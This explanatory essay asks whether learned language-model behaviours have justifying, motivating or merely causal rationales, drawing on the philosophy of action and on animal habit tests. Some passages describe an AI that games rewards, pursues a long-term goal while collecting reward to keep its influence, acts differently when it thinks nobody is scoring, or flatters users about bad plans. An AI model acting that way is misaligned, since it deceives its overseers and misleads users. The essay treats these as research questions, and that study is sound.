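# Learned model behaviours without a justifying rationale: explanation by causes and by reasons

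## What it means for a learned behaviour to have a rationale

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up most of their habits in training. A model may number its points or end a recipe with a caution even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. Here, "learned behaviour" means a habit that forms as a training procedure adjusts the model. Some learned behaviours are easy to defend, such as warning against mixing bleach with ammonia, which releases a poisonous gas. Others have a known cause but, as far as anyone can show, no justification. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), for example, traces a habit of mentioning goblins to rewards that unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Most cases are less clear than these two, partly because people use the word "rationale" for several different things. Separating these meanings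 takes some background on how developers train a model and what philosophers mean by a reason.

### How training produces behaviour

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, called neurons, joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights to improve the model's performance. The standard for good performance changes from one stage of training to the next.

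In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. CSET's *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example. Given the words "to be or not to", a model might confidently predict "the". The next word in the text is "be", so the loss (a number that measures how far the prediction missed) is high, and the algorithm changes the weights to make "the" less likely in that position and "be" more likely. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, which can continue a document but struggles to refuse harmful requests and has not learned to think through problems. A base model picks up the habits of its training text, so if cookery pages tend to close with a note on raw egg, it will tend to close recipes that way too.

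In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the answers they want and train the model to predict them, again word by word. After this stage, the model answers questions instead of merely continuing them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task instead of copying a given answer. A grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader may be a person or a smaller model that predicts what people would prefer. For mathematics and code, the grader can be a program that checks the answer. In a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called training on such checkable rewards the major new stage of 2025. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about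 this part of training, adds that reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts that the model already makes. A strange habit therefore has to appear occasionally, for whatever cause, before a reward can make it common.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without intermediate steps answers "sugar cube" and then defends the answer line by line. A reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them, and settles on the coffee bean. Experiments are needed to determine whether a chain of thought records why the model answered as it did.

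Developers choose the training text, the examples and the grader, but not what the weights end up encoding. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes AI assistants as "grown" rather than programmed like ordinary software. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. They define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond watching their outputs. A basic tool for this is ablation, removing something to see what changes. A researcher might silence a group of neurons, delete a sentence from a chain of thought, or retrain the model without one of its reward signals. If the behaviour then disappears, that is evidence that the missing piece contributed to it.

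### Three kinds of reason

Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" may want a defence of the behaviour or a history of how it came about, and philosophers of action have terms for the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason by the question each answers.

A justifying reason, which the survey calls a normative reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. If a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, that is a justifying reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A behaviour can have a justifying reason and still be the wrong thing to do, because other reasons can outweigh it. For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the joke may also embarrass someone, and the embarrassment may matter more.

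A motivating reason is the consideration someone acts on. If a minister brings in a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce obesity, that consideration both counts in favour of the tax and motivates her. If she brings it in because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks, the tax has just as much in its favour, but none of that is why she acted.

Explanatory reasons are the widest class, because any fact that explains why something happened counts as one, even if it favours nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Othello to distinguish them from justifying and motivating reasons. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so he has no justifying reason (even supposing that infidelity could ever favour murder). Her supposed infidelity motivates him. The fact that he believes in it explains the killing, but he does not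 weigh that fact about his own mind when he deliberates about her.

Other explanations leave out the agent's point of view altogether. The survey adapts an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn of someone who turns on a radio out of a brute disposition and sees nothing good about doing so. The disposition explains why the person's hand moves, but the person does not seem to be acting for a reason. Motivating reasons may still be causes of what people do, and Donald Davidson influentially argued that they are.

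### Two warnings about egg

To see how these distinctions apply to a trained model, suppose a developer trains one to help home cooks. In reinforcement learning, graders score its recipes against a checklist, which gives a point if the dish contains raw egg and the answer warns that raw egg can carry salmonella. The checklist has no penalty for needless warnings. Because someone assembled the training set carelessly, 98% of the requests are for dishes with raw egg, such as mayonnaise, chocolate mousse and tiramisu.

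A user asks a trained model for a mayonnaise recipe, and the model adds a warning about raw egg. Another user asks for a hummus recipe, and the model adds the same warning, although hummus contains no egg.

The same training history explains both warnings. On this line of the checklist, a model that warns only where there is raw egg and a model that warns under every recipe each score an average of 0.98 points per recipe, while a model that never warns scores nothing. The reward strongly favours warning but gives no incentive to check the ingredients. A penalty of half a point for each needless warning would have changed little, because the model that always warns would lose only 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 points per recipe, about a hundredth of what it gains by warning.

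CSET describes a real medical model that learned a shortcut of this sort. It predicted disease from chest X-rays by relying on watermarks that showed which hospital had produced the image. The watermarks improved its predictions on the training data, but they have no bearing on whether a patient is ill.

Only the mayonnaise warning has a justifying reason. The mayonnaise contains raw egg, which can carry salmonella, and the reader is about to eat it. The hummus warning might remind people of a hazard they could meet in some other dish, but that would equally favour a note about raw chicken under every hummus recipe. One can find some remote benefit in nearly any behaviour, so a consideration should count as a justifying reason only if it favours this behaviour in this setting. The hummus warning clearly fails this test, though other cases will be borderline.

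### Three things "rationale" can mean

Someone who claims that the egg warning has a rationale may mean only that there is a good reason to give it. We can check that claim against the recipe and what is known about salmonella, without examining the model's internals. In this sense, the warning has a rationale when the recipe is for mayonnaise made with raw egg, but not when it is for hummus, which contains no egg.

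A more demanding claim is that the model gives the warning because of the consideration that favours it. Whether a language model can have motivating reasons in the full sense is disputed, but a weaker version of the claim requires only that the egg in the recipe prompts the warning, and that the warning would not have appeared without it. A good warning can fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who glances at a stopped clock, reads five o'clock and leaves for an appointment, when by chance it really is five. Some philosophers hold that this person was lucky and was not guided by the fact that it was five. Their verdict is contested for people with justified beliefs. A model that puts the same sentence under every recipe is right about mayonnaise only because mayonnaise happens to contain egg, and the verdict seems harder to reject in that case.

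The hummus warning could have two different sources. Perhaps the user described hummus as a creamy dip like aioli, and something in the model's processing wrongly registered it as a dish made with raw egg. The warning would then be a response to a supposed fact, as Othello's act was. It would be an intelligible mistake, and better information about the ingredients should correct it. Or perhaps the model attaches the warning to recipes as such, in which case the warning is not based on any consideration, not even a false one, and a list of ingredients would make no difference. The wording is identical in both cases, so a reader who sees only the warning cannot tell which happened.

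People also say that a model does something "because training rewarded it". A behaviour's selection rationale is the fact about training that made the behaviour more likely. Both egg warnings have the same selection rationale, which is that the graders gave points for egg warnings in a training set where nearly every dish had egg. A selection rationale is an explanatory reason, and it may not justify the behaviour at all. The term can mislead because the person who put egg warnings on the graders' checklist had a good justifying reason, which was to spare cooks from food poisoning. That reason justified adding the line to the checklist, but it does not justify every behaviour that the line produced.

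A selection rationale also does not settle what prompts the behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, treats training as selecting among "cognitive patterns" inside a model. Several very different patterns could produce whatever behaviour training rewards most. One aims at reward itself, or at something close to it. Another pursues a long-term goal and collects reward to keep its influence after training. A third, which the post calls a kludge, is a collection of narrower aims that happened to correlate with reward on the training tasks.

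In the invented kitchen, each of these models would warn about mayonnaise for as long as the graders were scoring. Afterwards, their behaviour could differ. A model that aimed at reward might drop the warning once it had grounds to think that nobody was scoring, while a patchwork that included "end recipes with the egg sentence" would still add it to the hummus recipe. The post acknowledges that this picture is simplified and leaves out the effect of a model's own deliberation on its motives, which might turn out to be the larger influence. That omission does not undermine the narrower claim that the same rewarded behaviour can come from different motivations.

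A behaviour is merely causal when training history explains it and nobody can show a justifying or motivating reason for it. This label is provisional, since someone may later find such a reason. The hummus warning is merely causal if the model adds it to every recipe, but not if someone finds that the model had taken the dish to contain egg.

For any learned behaviour, then, the question is whether it has a rationale, in which of these senses, and on what evidence. Each sense requires different evidence. Food science and a list of ingredients can establish whether there is a reason to give an egg warning. Training records can show what the graders rewarded, if the developer kept them and allows access. It is hardest to establish what prompts the warning. More requests for ordinary mayonnaise would not help, since every candidate explanation predicts the same warning. A researcher has to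 change the ingredients while keeping the rest of the request fixed, or remove part of the model, and see whether the warning disappears. Asking the model would be easier but less reliable, since it might say that raw egg can carry salmonella, which is true, even when explaining an egg warning on hummus made without egg.

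## How explaining by reasons differs from explaining by causes

Someone who knocks a cup off a table might explain it by saying "To get your attention" or "Something startled me." The first answer gives a reason, because it states what the person saw in doing it. The second gives a cause, and being startled doesn't count in favour of knocking a cup over. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how the two answers differ, and in particular about whether a reason is a kind of cause. The dispute matters for trained models because everything they do has causes, so if reasons and causes excluded one another, no model could do anything for a reason.

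### Anscombe's question

The startled person and the cup come from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which did much to found the modern philosophy of action. Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a certain sense, where a positive answer gives a reason for acting. She admits that this risks being circular, since "reason for acting" is part of what needs explaining, so she looks at the answers that reject the question.

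In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh imagines spraying his lawn with grass killer, believing it is weed killer. If a neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer on his lawn, he can only say he didn't know he was. If the neighbour asks why he is spraying his lawn, he can answer that he wants to kill the weeds. The spraying is intentional under the description "spraying his lawn" and unintentional under "spraying grass killer on his lawn". The question "Why?" also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk the body sometimes gives on the edge of sleep. Nor does it apply when the answer gives evidence ("I'll probably go for a run, I usually do on Sundays") or a mere cause.

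The startled person is a hard case for Anscombe because he knows immediately what made him jump, without observing himself or inferring it, and people usually know their reasons in the same way. His jump still has a cause and no reason, so immediate knowledge of what produced one's behaviour does not turn the cause into a reason.

Someone who answers "For no particular reason" when asked why they did something accepts the question and says that they had no reason. Anscombe compares this to answering "None" when asked how much money is in your pocket. An action can therefore be intentional although the agent has no reason for it, and much of what people do from habit or affection may be like this. But Anscombe adds that the answer does not always make sense. If a man carried every book in a library up to the roof and said he did it for no particular reason, we would not understand him, although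 his English would be fine. She also argues that this could not be the only answer anyone ever gave, because then there would be no such question and no intentional action.

A behaviour can lack a reason in two ways. A doodle and a hiccup both lack one, but it makes sense to ask someone her reason for doodling and not her reason for hiccuping.

Anscombe's most useful example of how a reason differs from being startled is revenge. "He killed my brother" mentions a past event, just as "there was a loud bang" does. But the avenger regards the killing as a harm and his own act as a harm in return, while the startled person need not see the bang as good or bad. She grants that the distinction is sometimes unclear, since "I put it down because he told me to" could report a decision to obey or something closer to a reflex. Still, she concludes that giving a motive is a way of interpreting an action,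 by showing how the agent saw it, and that the motive does not cause the action.

### Davidson's argument

Many philosophers of the period agreed with her. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not give Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. Davidson overturned this consensus in a 1963 article, which is now the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

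Davidson takes a reason to be a pair of mental states: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, I flip a switch because I want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it. The attitude can be a mere yen. Davidson describes a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks, even as he gives in, that it is worth doing. The yen still shows what appealed to him, so in a thin sense it justifies the act from his point of view. It is not a justifying reason in the ordinary sense, because nothing about paint counts in favour of drinking it.

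Davidson therefore reads "for no reason" differently, as meaning that the person had no reason beyond wanting to do the thing. He and Anscombe can agree that doodling is intentional while disagreeing about whether the doodler has a reason for it.

The argument itself is short:

1. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, and yet not do it for that reason.
2. So when someone does act for a reason, something more must be true than that she had the reason and acted.
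3. That further thing is whatever "because" expresses in "she did it because she had that reason".
4. Causation is the best candidate, since we already understand how a cause explains its effect and nobody has supplied a satisfactory alternative.
5. So the reason she acted on is a cause of what she did.

Capraru illustrates the argument in *Why are people often rational?* with Amelie, who could travel to Chicago to meet Carol or to meet Steve. Both would be reasons for the trip, but she goes only to meet Carol. A list of what favours going to Chicago would include both friends, so it doesn't show which one she goes to meet. On Davidson's view, her wish to see Carol is the reason that causes her to go.

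The first premise is hard to deny. Davidson adds that people can be wrong about which of their reasons they acted on. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and may wrongly believe they acted on the more flattering motive.

Davidson's opponents answered the third premise by arguing that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to do it, so we understand the raised arm as a signal. Davidson replies that a driver with the same knowledge in the same situation could raise his arm for some other reason, perhaps to wave at a friend, so the pattern leaves out the connection between the reason and the action.

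The fourth premise is the weakest because it makes the argument an inference to the best available explanation, which holds only until someone produces a better one. Davidson does answer some objections to the argument. One objection is that causes seem to require laws, and there is no strict law that people who want light flip switches. But someone who watches a rock break a window knows that the rock broke it without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. Another objection is that if something causes my action, the action merely happens to me. Davidson answers that some of the causes are the agent's own attitudes, and that an action can be free and intentional because those attitudes are reasons as well as causes. If he is right, finding a mechanism behind a behaviour does not by itself show that it wasn't done for a reason.

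### The climber

Davidson also raised the best-known problem for his own account. In a 1973 essay, he describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens.

The climber has a reason to loosen his hold, in Davidson's thin sense, and the reason causes the loosening. But he does not let go for that reason, and he does not let go intentionally. So a reason has to cause an action "in the right way". Adding a further step, such as a desire to let go that the original want and belief produce, does not help, because that desire might unnerve him too. In 1963 Davidson expected to be able to define the right way without circularity, but ten years later he wrote that he despaired of doing so.

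Philosophers disagree about how much deviant causal chains damage causal theories of action. Anscombe thought the problem fatal. She argued that whatever causal connection someone identified, we could still ask whether the person acted for the sake of the end. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's refusal to specify the right way for reasons to cause an action, and finds a valuable insight in it. *On deviant causal chains* (2009), a short article in *Analysis*, argues that causal theories of action don't need a general criterion of deviance.

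Even without a general criterion, the climber's case shows that testing behaviour by removing things can mislead. If either his want or his belief were removed, his hand would stay closed, so an experimenter who tried both would find that the loosening depends on each and might conclude that he let go for that reason. A more informative test would change what he has to do to get what he wants. Suppose the other man hangs from a clip that opens only when the climber squeezes it hard. A climber who acts on his wish will squeeze, while one who loses his nerve will slacken his grip, although slackening now achieves nothing. This test distinguishes the unnerved climber from a murderous one, but it does not define "the right way", and a philosopher could probably invent a stranger case that passes it.

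### Explaining reasons without causes

Davidson's argument fails if something other than causation can make a reason the one someone acted on. Capraru, who sides with Davidson about causes, concedes that opponents of their view have now found several plausible candidates.

George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that facts about an agent's purpose do not reduce to facts about causes. On their view, Amelie's trip is explained by its purpose, which is to meet Carol. Explanations that cite an action's purpose are called teleological. Carl Ginet appeals instead to an intention that accompanies the action. If Amelie intends to meet Carol by travelling to Chicago, then meeting Carol is her reason for going, whether or not the intention caused the trip.

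Singh finds another alternative in Anscombe. When someone waves to get a friend's attention, she understands her waving as a way of getting it, and that understanding is part of what makes it the action it is. Her reason is therefore part of the action's structure rather than a separate state behind it. Singh thinks this avoids the climber's problem because it leaves no gap between reason and action for a wayward cause to enter. But he notes Sarah Paul's argument that views like Anscombe's face a similar problem.

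A more moderate reply is that explanations by reasons presuppose causes without citing them. Sehon accepts that every purposeful act has a causal story, but denies that these stories share anything physical science could identify. One could go further and grant that reasons always cause the actions they explain, while denying that causing those actions is what makes them the reasons for acting. A kick or header causes nearly every goal in football, but the result counts as a goal only because of the rules. Similarly, a complete and true account of the events in Amelie's brain might not show that she went for Carol's sake.

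Megan Fritts proposes a simpler test, by which Amelie travels for Carol's sake if she would not be travelling unless she were meeting Carol. Backup reasons are a problem for this test. Fritts herself imagines buying eggs because she has a crush on the stallholder, when she also plans to make omelettes and would have gone for the eggs anyway. She has a reply to this case, so Capraru constructs a harder one. A shopper goes to the supermarket for discounted avocados and never thinks about yogurt, although he is running out of it. Without the discount, he might have remembered the yogurt and gone to the same shop. He went for the avocados, but his trip may not have depended on them. This reverses the climber's case, in which the hold depended on a reason that he did not act on.

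Given these alternatives, Capraru thinks that causalists need a better argument than Davidson's. Capraru's own argument starts from the fact that people often do what they have reason to do. Knowing someone's reasons lets us predict what she will do, fallibly but much better than chance. This is unsurprising if having a reason helps to produce the action, but otherwise our frequent rationality looks like an enormous coincidence. Capraru compares it to the way so many biological traits suit the organisms that have them, which biologists explain by natural selection.

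Anticausalists could reply that some third thing produces both the reasons and the matching actions. Capraru allows that cognitive science might one day find such a common cause, but he thinks the burden lies with his opponents until it does. They could also say that intentions cause actions and that people form their intentions "in the light of" their reasons. They would then have to explain what "in the light of" means. If it means that reasons cause intentions, then reasons still cause actions indirectly.

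This is a good argument for the modest claim that our reasons are among the causes of what we do. It gives less support to the claim that something is the reason for an action because it causes the action. Capraru defends that stronger claim by arguing that any alternative to causation would have to be present wherever causation is, which would be a second coincidence. But someone who believes in irreducible purposes could say that acting for a purpose requires causation but is not just a matter of causation, much as scoring a goal requires kicking the ball but is not just kicking it.

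### Which causes count

If Davidson is right, explanations by reasons are causal explanations, so a behaviour can have both a cause and a reason. The important distinction is then whether the cause produces the behaviour through a consideration in its favour. Amelie's wish to see Carol does this, because it leads her to make the trip through what there is to be said for going. A loud bang that makes someone knock over a cup does not, because no consideration in favour of knocking it over is involved. The climber's want and belief do favour letting go, but they loosen his grip by unnerving him, not because they favour it. A warning that appears because a recipe contains raw egg is therefore like Amelie's trip, while a warning that follows every recipe is like the startled person knocking over the cup.

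Everyday cases are subtler. The philosopher Sandis points out that the smell of bread may move him to enter a shop and buy a loaf without being his reason for buying it. An advertisement showing beautiful people on a yacht may get him to buy a brand of rum, even though his reason is that the rum is supposed to be good.

A consideration can also explain behaviour without being a good one. In *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, Grüne-Yanoff (2008) describes villages in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths varied with it. Mothers followed local custom although they could presumably see that more infants died in some villages than in others. One woman who had moved from the north met condemnation and threats when she breastfed, so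 she would have had a reason to conform. On Grüne-Yanoff's reading, most mothers copied their neighbours without ever weighing the matter. He counts this as an explanation by the agents' attitudes, since each mother believed that others followed the custom and intended to do the same. One could also say that nobody's reasons explain why the custom spread. The same doubt will arise about any system that learns by imitating text.

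Capraru objects to the principle that, when it is unclear which reason someone acted on, we should choose the one that makes the most sense of the behaviour. He argues that this makes people out to be far more rational than they are. A procrastinator, for example, acts on her poor reasons for putting work off even though she has excellent reasons to start. Capraru attributes a principle of this kind to Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro, who think that we explain actions by making sense of them and not by finding their causes.

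The two views also differ on what could count as evidence. On Davidson's view, the poisoner can be wrong about why he did it, so an investigator might in principle correct him. Singh reads Anscombe as denying this. On Anscombe's account, a reason is what makes sense of the action from the agent's own perspective, and if a psychoanalyst later persuades someone to accept a hidden motive, that does not make it the reason he had. Singh expects many readers to find this hard to accept. If Anscombe is right, experiments that remove parts of a system can reveal causes but can never show that an agent is wrong about its reasons. Experimenters who hope to show this are relying on something closer to Davidson's view.

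### Where a reason comes from

Reasons have causes too. Suppose Amelie and Carol are friends because a university lottery assigned them to the same room. The lottery helps explain Amelie's trip to Chicago, because without it she would not have had Carol as a friend to visit. But the lottery is not her reason for going, and she may have forgotten it.

The psychologist Bertram Malle calls background of this kind the causal history of reasons. It includes whatever led someone to have her reasons, such as her upbringing, personality or culture. She need not be aware of these factors or think that they count in favour of anything. Sandis similarly points out that past trauma can explain why someone took a certain fact to be a reason without being a reason itself.

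A conversation in Bridges's *Beyond 'Rationalism'* (2023) shows how far back a causal history can go. A woman drives downtown to get a haircut. When her friend asks why she didn't take the train, she blames the reduced timetable, which she blames on the mayor's handling of the budget. The friend might later tell people that the woman drove because of the mayor, and that could be a fair explanation, depending on what they want to know. But Bridges holds that giving someone's reason means giving the point the action had for her, which in this case was to get a haircut.

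A model's training may explain why it responds to raw egg in a recipe with a warning, while the egg itself prompts the warning. A warning that the model adds to every recipe also comes from training, but it isn't a response to a reason such as raw egg.

The genetic fallacy is inferring that something is false or unjustified merely from how it came about. Suppose Amelie and Carol became friends after a lottery brought them together. Their friendship gives Amelie a reason to visit Carol now, even though it started by chance. Similarly, a child may learn that seven eights are fifty-six out of fear of a teacher. The fear is no evidence that the answer is right, but anyone can check it by counting.

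The origin of a belief does sometimes affect whether it is justified, though. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The belief is true, but if you discovered that yours came from the pill, you would not be justified in being confident until you had checked, because the pill would have given you the same belief had Napoleon won. Arguments that challenge a belief in this way, by appealing to its origin, are called debunking arguments. Guy Kahane gives them two premises, that some process explains why a person holds the belief and that this process does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified.

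Stopping at the first premise is the genetic fallacy. The second premise needs its own evidence about what the process was sensitive to. Even a successful debunking argument does not show that the belief is false, and a decent history of the Napoleonic Wars would restore your justification.

Training produces all of a trained model's behaviour, so the fact that training produced a behaviour does not establish whether it is justified. Suppose graders reward a model for calling business plans promising, however bad the plans are. If the model then calls a plan promising, its praise is no evidence that the plan is good, because it would have praised a bad plan too. The plan may still be good, and its figures may support that conclusion. Now suppose a program checks the model's arithmetic and rewards only correct answers. In this case, knowing how the model was trained gives us some reason to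 trust its answers, at least on sums like the ones it trained on.

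## Human behaviour done for no reason

People do many things without being able to give a reason. A patient's leg kicks when a doctor taps the knee, and an angry man kicks a door. Both can be described as happening "for no reason", but the patient isn't acting at all, while the angry man knows what he is doing and could have stopped himself. Philosophers and psychologists have separate names for cases like these. The differences matter for trained models because evidence that a model has a habit, for example, would not show that it has anything like anger.

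### Reflexes and unnoticed movements

A reflex is an involuntary response that a stimulus triggers through a fixed nerve pathway. The physiologist Charles Sherrington made reflexes central to the study of the nervous system in the early twentieth century. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the tap stretches a thigh muscle. One nerve carries a signal to the spinal cord and another makes the muscle contract, so the leg kicks even if the patient wants to keep still.

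Brian O'Shaughnessy described a different kind of case in *The Will* (1980). Someone absorbed in a book may move his tongue around his mouth without noticing. Unlike the patient, he can stop as soon as he notices, so the movement seems to be something he does rather than something that happens to him. But he had no purpose in moving it. O'Shaughnessy calls such behaviour sub-intentional, meaning an act that isn't intentional under any description. The man who sprayed grass killer on his lawn by mistake was at least spraying his lawn intentionally, whereas the reader didn't mean to do anything with his tongue.

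Anscombe's question "Why are you doing that?" distinguishes doodling from something a person does without noticing while reading. The doodler can answer "For no particular reason", but the reader has to say that he didn't know he was doing it.

### Actions done out of emotion

In "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse discusses things that people do knowingly and on purpose, such as ruffling someone's hair out of love, gouging holes in a photograph out of hatred, or covering one's face in the dark out of shame. As Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, summarise her view, an action is arational if it meets three conditions:

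1. The action is intentional.
2. The agent does not do it for a reason, understood as a desire paired with a suitable belief.
3. The agent would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion.

She argues against the view, which Davidson made standard, that a desire and a belief lie behind every intentional action. Suppose Jane hates Joan and gouges the eyes out of a photograph of Joan. Jane wants to do this, but it is hard to find a belief that, together with this desire, would explain her act. If she believed that damaging the photograph would hurt Joan, her act would make sense as a means to an end, but she believes nothing so absurd.

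Hursthouse considers two more sensible explanations. Jane may gouge the photograph because she wants to express her hatred and believes this will express it, or because she wants pleasure and expects to get some this way. Hursthouse replies that people often do such things without separately wishing to express anything or expecting pleasure. She allows exceptions, such as a parent who has an ordinary reason for ruffling a child's hair because she might do it to show the child that she is loved.

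Michael Smith replied in 1998 that Hursthouse had missed an obvious desire and belief. A widower who rolls around in his dead wife's clothes wants to roll around in them, and he believes that he can do so by moving as he is moving. Smith admits that this tells us very little until we add that the man is grieving, since grief disposes people to want things of this kind. But he thinks the rolling is an action only because of the desire and belief. Kovach and De Lancey object that if grief disposes people to act in these ways, we can explain the rolling by the grief without mentioning the desire or belief.

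Peter Goldie thinks Smith has picked the wrong desire. Hatred makes a desire to scratch out Joan's own eyes immediately intelligible. Civilised restraint stops Jane from trying, so she only wishes for it and attacks the photograph instead. Scarantino and Nielsen point out that people imagine a great deal without acting on it, so the wish does not explain why Jane picks up the scissors. Goldie concedes that some cases have no such symbolic link. Kicking a table out of anger, for example, need not stand for kicking anyone, and he accepts that Hursthouse's explanation may be right there.

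Scarantino and Nielsen treat an emotion as a tendency towards some kind of action that takes priority over the agent's other aims. On their account, some of Hursthouse's examples are ordinary attempts to achieve the emotion's aim. Others resemble the displacement behaviour of animals whose motives are blocked or in conflict, as when two cockerels about to fight start pecking at the ground.

Smith's reply saves the standard view, but the pair he offers is available for nearly anything that anyone does on purpose, including drinking a can of paint. It shows that the widower had a reason in Davidson's thin sense, since the act appealed to him, but it does not supply a consideration in favour of rolling around in clothes. If "reason" means such a consideration, Hursthouse's main point survives.

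### Alief

Unlike Jane's action, some behaviour goes against what the person believes. Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2007) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim. Visitors who step onto it believe that it will hold, or they would stay off. Yet one woman clutched the side with one hand and a security guard with the other, and would not move towards the transparent centre.

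Gendler calls the state behind such behaviour an alief, a mental state in which a representation of something, a feeling, and a readiness to act are linked by association. Something in the person or their surroundings sets it off. On the Skywalk, the three parts are the sight of a long drop, fear, and muscles preparing to retreat. Paul Rozin and colleagues found a similar reaction to a harmless object. In their study, people who had eaten a piece of fudge were reluctant to eat more of it when it was shaped like dog faeces, although they knew the ingredients were the same.

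These people do not act as if they were unsure and taking a risk. Someone who throws a dart at a friend's photograph isn't relieved afterwards to find the friend unhurt. Nor are they deceiving themselves, since they readily say that the fudge is harmless. Gendler rules out forgetting with an experience of her own. She once flew to a meeting without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining that she needed the money because she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put it in.

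Aliefs can also be useful. People who set their watches five minutes fast know the real time, but seeing the later time still makes them hurry.

Critics doubt that explaining these examples requires a new kind of mental state, because ordinary beliefs may also be automatic and linked by association. Even if the critics are right, the examples show that a person can sincerely and correctly report a belief while something else drives part of her behaviour.

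### Habit and the devaluation test

Gendler's search for her wallet also looks like a habit. Philosophers of action have tended to neglect habits, which *Habits in action* (Pollard, 2002) set out to correct, but psychologists have an exact definition of habit and a test for it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) explains that people and animals choose a goal-directed action for the outcome they expect from it. With a habitual action, a cue that accompanied earlier rewards sets off the response, even if the person or animal no longer wants the outcome.

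Both kinds of action look the same while the outcome is still worth having. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or the lever may simply set off the pressing. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a way of telling these apart in the early 1980s, called outcome devaluation:

1. Train the animal to press a lever for food.
2. Make the food unattractive without involving the lever, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats.
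3. Return the animal to the lever, deliver no food, and count the presses.

The food has to be absent in the last step. If pressing still produced food that the rat disliked, the rat could learn from that to stop, and the experimenter would no longer be measuring what it had learned before. A goal-directed rat should press less from the start because it no longer wants the food, while a rat pressing out of habit should carry on.

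In an experiment published in 1982, Adams trained some rats for 100 rewarded lever presses and others for 500. He then paired the sugar pellets they had earned with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats were given the lever again, without pellets, those with less training pressed less than comparison rats that had not learned to dislike the pellets. Those with more training pressed about as much as their comparison group. The extra practice had apparently turned an action aimed at pellets into a response to the lever. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that later studies often found the same pattern, and that animals' actions remain sensitive to devaluation of the reward after damage to the brain's dorsolateral striatum.

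Long practice has been a less reliable way to produce habits in people. Schulz and Scheuber describe five attempts by de Wit and colleagues to do this with healthy volunteers, all of which failed. Daily life may still be full of habits, since a laboratory task cannot reproduce years of locking the same front door. But frequent repetition alone does not show that an action has become a habit in this sense.

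A rat that passes the test by no longer pressing is sensitive to what the food is worth, but it may not be working out the consequences of its actions step by step. An animal that can't plan could still store a prediction of what tends to follow each action. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that such an animal would adjust quickly when an outcome lost its value, but not when the experimenter changed which actions led where.

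No study seems to have run the devaluation test on a language model by late 2026. Schulz and Scheuber propose doing so by rewarding a model for particular responses to particular cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by cutting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the model that it is worthless, and test both copies without feedback.

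Unlike a rat, a language model has read descriptions of habits, so it might keep responding because overtrained subjects usually do so in stories. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber suggest describing the training history to an untrained copy. If that copy behaves the same way, the trained model's behaviour does not show that training produced a habit.

Some existing experiments come fairly close to testing models for habits. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of tasks, such as writing an essay or translating a text from Chinese. The prompts in each pair differed only in what would happen if the model succeeded. Judges who could not see the promised outcome then compared the results to find out whether the models did better work for outcomes they preferred. According to the paper's subtitle, there was a gap between the models' preferences and their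 behaviour. This gap does not show that the models acted from habit, because nobody had first trained them to do the work for one of these outcomes and then taken away its value.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead changed the layout of a grid in which a model had to reach a goal, while keeping the task equally difficult. The paper warns that a model may fail repeatedly because it lacks the ability, not because it lacks the goal. Likewise, a model that keeps responding after devaluation may not have understood that the outcome is now worthless.

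### Skinner's pigeons

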